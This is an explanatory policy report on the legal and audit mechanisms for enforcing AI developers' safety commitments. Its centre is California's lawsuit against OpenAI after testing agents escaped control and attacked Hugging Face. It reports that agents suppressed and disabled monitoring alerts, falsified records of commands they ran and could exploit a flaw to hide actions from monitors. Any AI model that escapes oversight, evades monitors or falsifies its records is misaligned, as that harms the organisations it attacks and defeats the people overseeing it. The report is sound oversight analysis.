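OpenAI could have avoided most of this by changing the sentence before release. SB 53 would have required only the new text and a justification. Instead, the company explained its reading in the system card and left the framework unchanged. If that explanation materially modified the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish a revised version, but if it was only a clarification, the old wording still applied.

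An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment in internal use.

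SB 53 does not let the Midas Project take its allegation to court, and no independent body could have settled the question before the model's release.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

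Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, so someone outside the company will look for breaches even if no employee comes forward. But an auditor who compares a developer's conduct with its framework could still pass one that keeps very modest promises. Gallagher makes this objection to most proposals for AI audits.

In the EU, by contrast, a developer's basic duty comes from the law rather than from its own framework. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, roughly the large-scale dangers they pose to health, safety or society. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

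A company can show that it meets this duty by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories agree to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

The Commission doesn't approve frameworks in advance, but it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. If a provider offers commitments during talks with the Commission about a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission make them binding by decision. This is closer to Braithwaite's proposal than anything in SB 53, because a regulator can judge the company's promises before giving them legal force.

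| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the framework? | No regulator routinely; the attorney general may examine it in a lawsuit | An office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers | The AI Office |
| Can a regulator reject it? | No | There is no approval before release | There is no approval before release, but the Commission can require stronger measures or restrict the model |
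| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine would be €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. It would mainly assess whether the provider met its duties under the Act, so it would not normally have to count broken promises. A company could follow its framework perfectly and the framework could still be inadequate under the Act, whereas SB 53's non-compliance penalty does not apply to a company that follows a weak framework.

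None of these laws requires a regulator's acceptance first, as the British offshore rules do.

### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

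The accord calls for an external auditor, which California does not require. SB 53 only makes a developer describe its approach to outside assessment and disclose how much of it took place. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It is not legally enforceable, so nobody could sue a company for breaking it by dismissing its auditor. The company might still be liable for deception if it kept advertising the audits after ending them.

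### Could federal law override the state laws?

Congress can override state law by statute, which lawyers call *pre-emption*. Under one of its clauses, California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. At the start of December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), and SB 53 remained in force.

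An earlier attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Trump administration then tried measures that didn't need Congress. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The same order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws are pre-empted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

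The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to pre-empt state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The group is surely right that an executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that existing federal law or the Constitution already forbids the state's rules. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, which could have provided an early test, but the state replaced the law before any court ruled.

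The administration has had more success with political pressure. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate, calling a bill much like SB 53 "unfixable". The bill died after passing a House committee without dissent (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

A June draft of a federal law by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to a three-year freeze. In July the pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. These areas include most of SB 53 and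 the Illinois audits. Because the bill refers to "new" obligations, it may not apply to laws already in force.

Then Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's elections. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is now rewriting the bill to pre-empt only less strict state laws, and she may go ahead without Obernolte. She has published a summary of this "floor" but not the full text.

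A federal floor would protect SB 53 only if somebody decided that SB 53 was the stricter law, which could be difficult. A federal statute might require audits, which California doesn't, but give developers 30 days to report an incident instead of California's 15. A court could reach different results depending on whether it compared the two laws as a whole or one provision at a time.

Technology companies would prefer a single standard. Speaking to the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said that inconsistent state requirements could burden smaller businesses most. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" in response to the idea of a three-year ban on state rules.

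The new Congress meets in January 2027. Any bill it passes will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. His administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

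## How is California supervising OpenAI's safety promises?

Besides SB 53, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can control OpenAI through an agreement the company signed with him in October 2025 and a lawsuit he filed against it in November 2026.

### The memorandum of October 2025

Bonta, California's attorney general, could bargain with OpenAI because he supervises charities that hold assets in the state, and OpenAI began as one. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business arm into a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and Bonta agreed not to object in return for commitments. The two sides recorded these in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney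 General's Office, 2025) dated 27 October.

Bonta announced the next day that the concessions he had secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). To that end, the memorandum mainly controls who makes safety decisions at OpenAI and what they may consider, and it contains very little about what they should decide.

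Clause 8 requires the new company's charter to make directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security issues. This rule would be hard to enforce, because a director who wants to release a model early can argue that doing so serves the mission. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On a literal reading, OpenAI also satisfies clause 8 as soon as the rule is in the charter, whether or not the directors follow it.

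Clauses 9 to 11 concern the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board:

- **Clause 9:** The company and the nonprofit must sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The attorney general gets a copy.
- **Clause 10:** The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and must receive the information its directors get.
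- **Clause 11:** The committee can require safeguards and even halt a release, including when the model is within the applicable risk thresholds. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

Clause 11 gives the committee a power but no duty to use it. If OpenAI released an untested model and the committee let it happen, OpenAI would not have broken that clause.

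Only clause 12 commits OpenAI to actual safety measures. Under it, the company "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", a requirement that almost any measure would satisfy.

Clauses 18 to 20 require OpenAI to keep the attorney general informed. Senior managers of the company must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also give him 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, such as a change in who controls the company, a new mission, or a move out of California. The notice gives him time to react, but the memorandum doesn't expressly let him veto the change.

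Under clause 24 of the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Clause 27 allows termination only if both sides agree in writing, but OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes.

### What the memorandum leaves out

The memorandum doesn't provide for a monitor, safety metrics or fixed penalties. The closest it comes to a monitor is clause 20, which lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But the nonprofit has to pay only for reviews of the changes that need 21 days' notice, so the attorney general would need other funding for an expert to examine how OpenAI tests its models.

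A judge needs metrics to measure compliance. In the California prison case, the court could compare a staff list with a 10% limit on empty posts, but a judge enforcing OpenAI's memorandum would have to decide whether directors had thought about profits. The memorandum also doesn't require OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework, so breaking a testing promise would not in itself breach the memorandum.

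If Bonta proved a breach, the judge would have to choose a remedy under general law, and OpenAI would risk contempt only if it then disobeyed the judge's order. Bonta also consented to the restructuring on the condition that what OpenAI had told him was accurate, so he might be able to reconsider his consent if it had misled him. That threat is hard to use except over a grave breach, since the nonprofit's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that has criticised the restructuring.

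In May 2026 another advocacy coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, urged Bonta to revisit the agreement and evaluate whether it protects the nonprofit's independence, according to the Economic Security Project. Bonta can evaluate the agreement on his own, but he would need OpenAI's consent to add a monitor or a schedule of fines to it.

### Delaware's parallel agreement

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also reviewed the restructuring. Under Delaware law, she represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is all of humanity. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped the idea after Jennings and Bonta intervened. This may be their most important achievement, because without it no nonprofit committee could stop a release.

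Delaware Attorney General Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on 28 October 2025, on conditions that largely match California's (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). They include the committee's power to halt releases and the rule about considering only the mission. The overlap is useful because Jennings could press OpenAI even if a future attorney general of California lost interest.

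### Has OpenAI kept its side?

The best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee uses its powers is testimony from its chair, Zico Kolter, in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Not For Private Gain quotes him saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

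This suggests the committee does more than approve releases automatically. But outsiders don't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. And because the company complied with the committee's requests, they don't show whether the committee could stop a release the company was determined to make.

The coalition doubts that the committee has the means to oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to support them. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in 2026 run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

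Even so, the coalition did not find a definite breach. It went through 20 commitments one by one in September 2026 and rated them as follows:

| Rating | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Uncertain | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| To be determined | 2 |

The eight "presumed compliant" ratings show how little outsiders can find out. For example, nothing is public about how often OpenAI meets the attorney general's office or what they discuss, so the coalition could only assume that the meetings take place.

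OpenAI had until late October 2026 to meet the two commitments still to be determined: to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, and to publish its first annual report on progress towards its mission. As of September it had done neither. These are the easiest promises in the memorandum to enforce, because a judge can easily check whether OpenAI has named a director or published a report, but keeping them would not ensure that OpenAI tests its models carefully.

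The memorandum does not cover the coalition's most specific complaint about safety. OpenAI had planned to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the "critical" level of capability, because the existing text sets out no safeguards for such models. It then classified Astra as critical for cyber capability without having made the update. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework, and it was adding safeguards in the meantime. The memorandum gives Bonta no direct way to hold OpenAI to updating the framework first.

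### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, running on experimental models, attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI, despite its public assurances of constant oversight, deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

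The state also alleges that this failure was one of many. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are incidents the company itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary and therefore a weak source, reports that one of these failures concerned the continuous monitoring that the Preparedness Framework calls for. The state is using OpenAI's safety plan as evidence that the company's public assurances were misleading, rather than asking the court to enforce the plan directly.

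This may work better than a claim that OpenAI broke a promise about the future, because "we monitor our tests constantly" is a statement about the present that is either true or false. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that the systems it uses to monitor its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". If OpenAI did tell the public that it constantly monitored tests of this kind, it will have trouble defending that statement. Its best defence may be that it was describing its general practice and never claimed to monitor every experiment.

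In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta accused OpenAI of having "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's own disclosures partly support this accusation. Its staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. These dates matter to Bonta's argument that the attack was foreseeable, although staff at the time may not have understood what they were seeing.

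### What would the state have to prove?

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance provisions of its Civil Code. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53 or the memorandum, but both may still be relevant to the case. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could probably support a claim under it. Bonta also reserved all his rights when he signed the memorandum, which makes it difficult for OpenAI to argue that the agreement protects it from other claims.

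| Legal basis | What the state would have to prove | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law, misleading statements | OpenAI's statements about its testing were likely to mislead the public | Whether the statements were specific enough and covered experimental models |
| Unfair Competition Law, unlawful conduct | OpenAI's business practices broke another law, for example on access to other people's computers | Such laws often depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack |
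| Public nuisance | The conduct affected a community or a considerable number of people, and its harm outweighs its social value | The known attacks hit particular organisations, and much of the wider harm is a future risk |
| SB 53 | OpenAI's framework covered this testing, and OpenAI did not follow it | OpenAI wrote a narrower framework for SB 53 that largely concerns models it has released |
| The memorandum | OpenAI broke a particular clause, for example by letting profit influence a safety decision | The evidence is in private board discussions |

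OpenAI could not avoid the nuisance claim by describing its tests differently. The state argues that a future loss of control could threaten any product or service that relies on a computer or the internet. OpenAI could reply that this is speculation and that the organisations its agents attacked can bring their own claims.

SB 53's penalties are much higher, but its penalty section doesn't provide for the kind of court order Bonta wants. The Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general seek such an order against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition, as the California Attorney General's Office explained in a complaint against the carmaker Hyundai.

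### What California wants the court to order

The $2,500 penalty per violation would apply separately to each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took in attacking Hugging Face, the total would be $88 million.

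The state also wants *disgorgement*, which would make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits could be far larger than the penalties, but the court would have to work out how much OpenAI earned from testing unsafely. The models in the July attack were still being tested, so the state may have to trace later profits to them or to the money OpenAI saved on safeguards.

The injunction is probably the most important remedy. Engadget reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. In such an order, a judge could define what OpenAI must monitor, set deadlines and appoint someone to check compliance, all of which the memorandum lacks.

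A court order would also prevent OpenAI from deciding alone when to resume training. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September, and according to Headwaters Wire the complaint gives 1 October as the date the pause ended. Six days may have been enough to fix the immediate problem, but OpenAI made that judgement itself. If a court had ordered the pause, OpenAI would have needed to satisfy the court before resuming.

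### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. Its spokesperson also said in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* that, since the attack, the company has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had also asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed.

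The point about other labs is true, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But it is a poor answer to the deception claim, because each company is responsible for its own statements about testing. It could be a better answer to the nuisance claim, where the judge may have to weigh this research's risks against its value. A judge might also hesitate to order one company to solve a problem that nobody in the industry has solved.

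OpenAI's improvements could help it too, because an injunction is less necessary if the company has already fixed its testing. Bonta argues that it hasn't. According to the Associated Press, he cites OpenAI's own October report that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That report makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that it has solved the problem, though it doesn't show that the new safeguards are useless.

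### The fight over documents

Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later, alleging that the company "failed to substantially comply". According to the complaint, OpenAI handed over public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders about some of the incidents, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, describes this as accusing OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigations.

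OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to do so. It could reasonably ask for more time, since seven weeks is not long to collect records of more than 80 incidents. It could also ask for confidential treatment, since some of the records may contain details that would help hackers. Neither reason would justify withholding a basic list of what happened.

A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from OpenAI about the attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

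Clause 18 of the memorandum requires OpenAI to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations" before their regular meetings, but it doesn't list the records OpenAI must produce or mention safety incidents. The lawsuit gives Bonta a stronger way to get information, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and testimony from the other, and a judge can punish a party that refuses an order to provide them.

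## How do monitors find out whether a plan is being followed?

The order or agreement that creates a monitor's job can give the monitor a right to see records and visit sites. A monitor should therefore not have to work without a full list of incidents, as California's attorney general did when suing OpenAI. The monitor turns each promise into something measurable, collects records, examines a sample, rates compliance, writes a report and answers the organisation's objections.

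### Turning a promise into a test

If a developer promises "appropriate monitoring of internal agents" (AI systems that carry out long tasks on the company's own computers), the promise is too vague to test. The monitor needs a more precise version, such as "Each month, our monitoring system will review every action in at least 99% of internal agent runs within an hour", where a run is one agent working on one task.

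To calculate the 99%, the monitor needs a full list of runs. It can get one from the system that allocates computing power, since an agent can't run without any. The monitoring system's own log isn't enough, because it may omit runs that escaped monitoring, and the company could then score 100% however many it missed.

Suppose the list has 200,000 runs for the month. The monitor picks 300 at random and checks whether the system reviewed each one in time. If the company had failed to review 1% of its runs in time, the chance of finding no failures among the 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The monitor could set the pass mark at zero failures, and a company that missed 1% or more would rarely pass.

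That pass mark would often fail a developer that meets the standard. A developer that misses only 0.5% of its runs is well within the standard, but the chance of finding no misses in a sample of 300 is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%, so it would fail more than three times in four. A larger sample is fairer. If the monitor checks 2,000 runs and allows up to 12 misses, the same developer passes about 79% of the time, while one that misses 1% still passes less than 5% of the time. The two sides should agree on these numbers before the first inspection, because afterwards each will know which rule favours it.

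The system can have perfect coverage and still miss bad behaviour, so the monitor could also plant 50 runs in which an agent deliberately misbehaves and require alerts on at least 45. Company inspectors in the drug factory Braithwaite describes ran a similar test by slipping an understrength sample into production.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, each sent one researcher to attack OpenAI's agent-monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A random sample of ordinary runs would probably have missed this weakness, which matters only when an agent exploits it. OpenAI said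 it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. A monitor enforcing a plan would check them by attacking the system again.

### Getting the records and checking them

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outside researchers also investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They could not search the company's systems themselves, but they could ask for data, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

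The first set of records was too narrow. It held about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search finds only behaviour that somebody thought to look for. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used the main message board, where the agents planned the attack. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

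To test whether this set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to an agent in their transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Monitors can use the same method to check a set of records against a second source. At PG&E, for example, the monitor's team compared the contractors' records with the trees.

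Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own records, as PG&E's contractors did. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The fakes that investigators found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed more convincing ones.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Using another company's model would reduce this risk, but OpenAI would then have to let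 a competitor's system read its confidential records.

METR had published a list of what such an investigation needs, which according to The Decoder includes the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or working copies of the test environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. At OpenAI the investigators got most of the transcripts and some conversations with staff. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers, and their agreement with the company excluded investigating how the behaviour had arisen in training.

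The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards from the investigation. The investigation could therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but it could not establish whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework. A monitor appointed to enforce that framework would have to start by assessing whether the safeguards were effective.

### Rating compliance and answering objections

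After sampling, a monitor rates each promise. The scale should distinguish promises the company broke from those it did not provide enough evidence to assess, because a broken promise calls for a correction or a penalty, whereas missing evidence calls for more access.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of problems such as its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its position, not that the risk was high.

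The organisation should see a draft, since some of its objections will be right. In the agent-monitoring example, the company might show that three of the failed runs never started. If the agreed definition counts only runs that performed at least one action, the monitor should remove those three from the sample.

Negotiation over a draft can also soften it. METR disclosed that, after feedback from OpenAI, it had corrected its account of the Hugging Face attack and also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. It said that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outside reviewers had affected some of its judgement calls, although it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but its admission shows how much a reviewer's work can be influenced by wanting to be invited back. A court-appointed monitor doesn't need the organisation's invitation, and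 can attach the organisation's objections to the report rather than edit the text to satisfy them.

### Who should choose and pay the monitor?

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from Gujarat, a state in western India where private auditors measure pollution from industrial plants. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year field experiment that compared this system with an alternative.

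Plants in the control group kept the old system. For the other group, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies carried out *back-checks*, meaning that they checked a random selection of the auditors' reports.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

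The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully, and the share of plants they falsely passed as compliant fell sharply. The plants then cut their pollution, probably because they could no longer count on auditors to pass them when their emissions were too high.

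Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so their main comparison doesn't show whether, for example, central payment would have worked without the back-checks. Monitors can still look for clustered results. If an unusual number of a developer's test scores fall just short of the threshold that would trigger expensive safeguards, a monitor should look closely at how the developer ran those tests.

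Some of the package would be difficult to apply to AI. In Gujarat, a second team could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, but an AI test may give the same score twice and still poorly predict what the model does elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results reveal much outside the specific settings tested. Back-checks would work better on promises about the company's conduct. In the agent-monitoring example, a second team could draw another sample from the same list of runs and compare the failure rates.

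Random assignment also requires auditors who can do each other's jobs. The few organisations that now examine frontier developers have different specialities, such as studying a model's internal workings or testing whether it deceives its developer. But a regulator could still choose among them, and a central fund could pay them.

At present, developers choose their own evaluators. METR takes no fee for assessments like the one at OpenAI, but it accepts free use of the developers' models, which it valued at about $400,000 for that investigation. Anthropic is paying Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, directly for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators working inside a developer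 should have no other significant business with it.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators similarly include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that one contract may not make it dependent on Anthropic, but their joint business still gives it a reason to keep Anthropic happy, the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment was designed to remove.

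### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. The company concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic picks its own evaluators and doesn't have to follow their recommendations.

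Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 5 October OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The developers feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or pass them to competitors, and one proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators work. OpenAI replied that it did not want approval rights over whole reports. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, but it did reserve the right to approve reports from evaluators it had not worked with before.

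Ten days later Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six METR employees have offices and equipment at Anthropic and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly object to without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish.

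OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing a team of six inside the company for four months to assess whether its models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI gives the assessors "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised.

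Apollo's terms also allow it to publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a promised test, but Apollo finds no record of this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't publish the claim. It can state that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn about the test.

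| Arrangement | What the outsiders can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages; conversations with staff; no use of the main model | METR, but OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Attack on OpenAI's monitoring system, July–August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | The researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact |
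| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | METR, apart from narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Apollo, apart from redactions of confidential information and the rule on employees' statements |

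### How much should the public see?

Developers have legitimate reasons for keeping some findings private. A detailed account of how to evade OpenAI's monitoring would help attackers until the company fixed the problem, and perhaps help the next model evade it too. But the public loses a lot of information. After the attack on the monitoring system, OpenAI received a 61-page report and everyone else got the summary. Soni and Mehraj add that the researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers couldn't judge how much was missing.

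A partial solution is to let a trusted outsider read the full version and assess the redactions. Readers still have to trust the outsider, but they don't have to rely on the organisation alone. METR did this for Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. METR (2026) also compared the public and original versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them.

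A regulator could require the monitor to send it the complete report and publish a redacted version. Officials could then act on findings that would be dangerous to publish. In the California prison case, the special master reported his findings to the judge, who could issue orders based on them.

### California's auditor registry

In September 2026 California Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, according to CIO Dive. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, which the state must open by January 2029. From then on, anyone must register before selling or carrying out an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with California law.

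The full text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires an auditor to judge whether the client has "implemented and adhered to internal safety standards and protocols" within the scope of the audit. If a developer commissions an audit of its compliance with SB 53, that wording covers whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor must also describe what it could not assess and any material gaps in the evidence. If this rule had applied to an audit of OpenAI's framework on the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, the auditor would have had to report many such limits and gaps.

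Under the independence rules, auditors may not evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the client in the previous twelve months, had material responsibility for what is being audited. Anyone can report misconduct to the state, which can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general.

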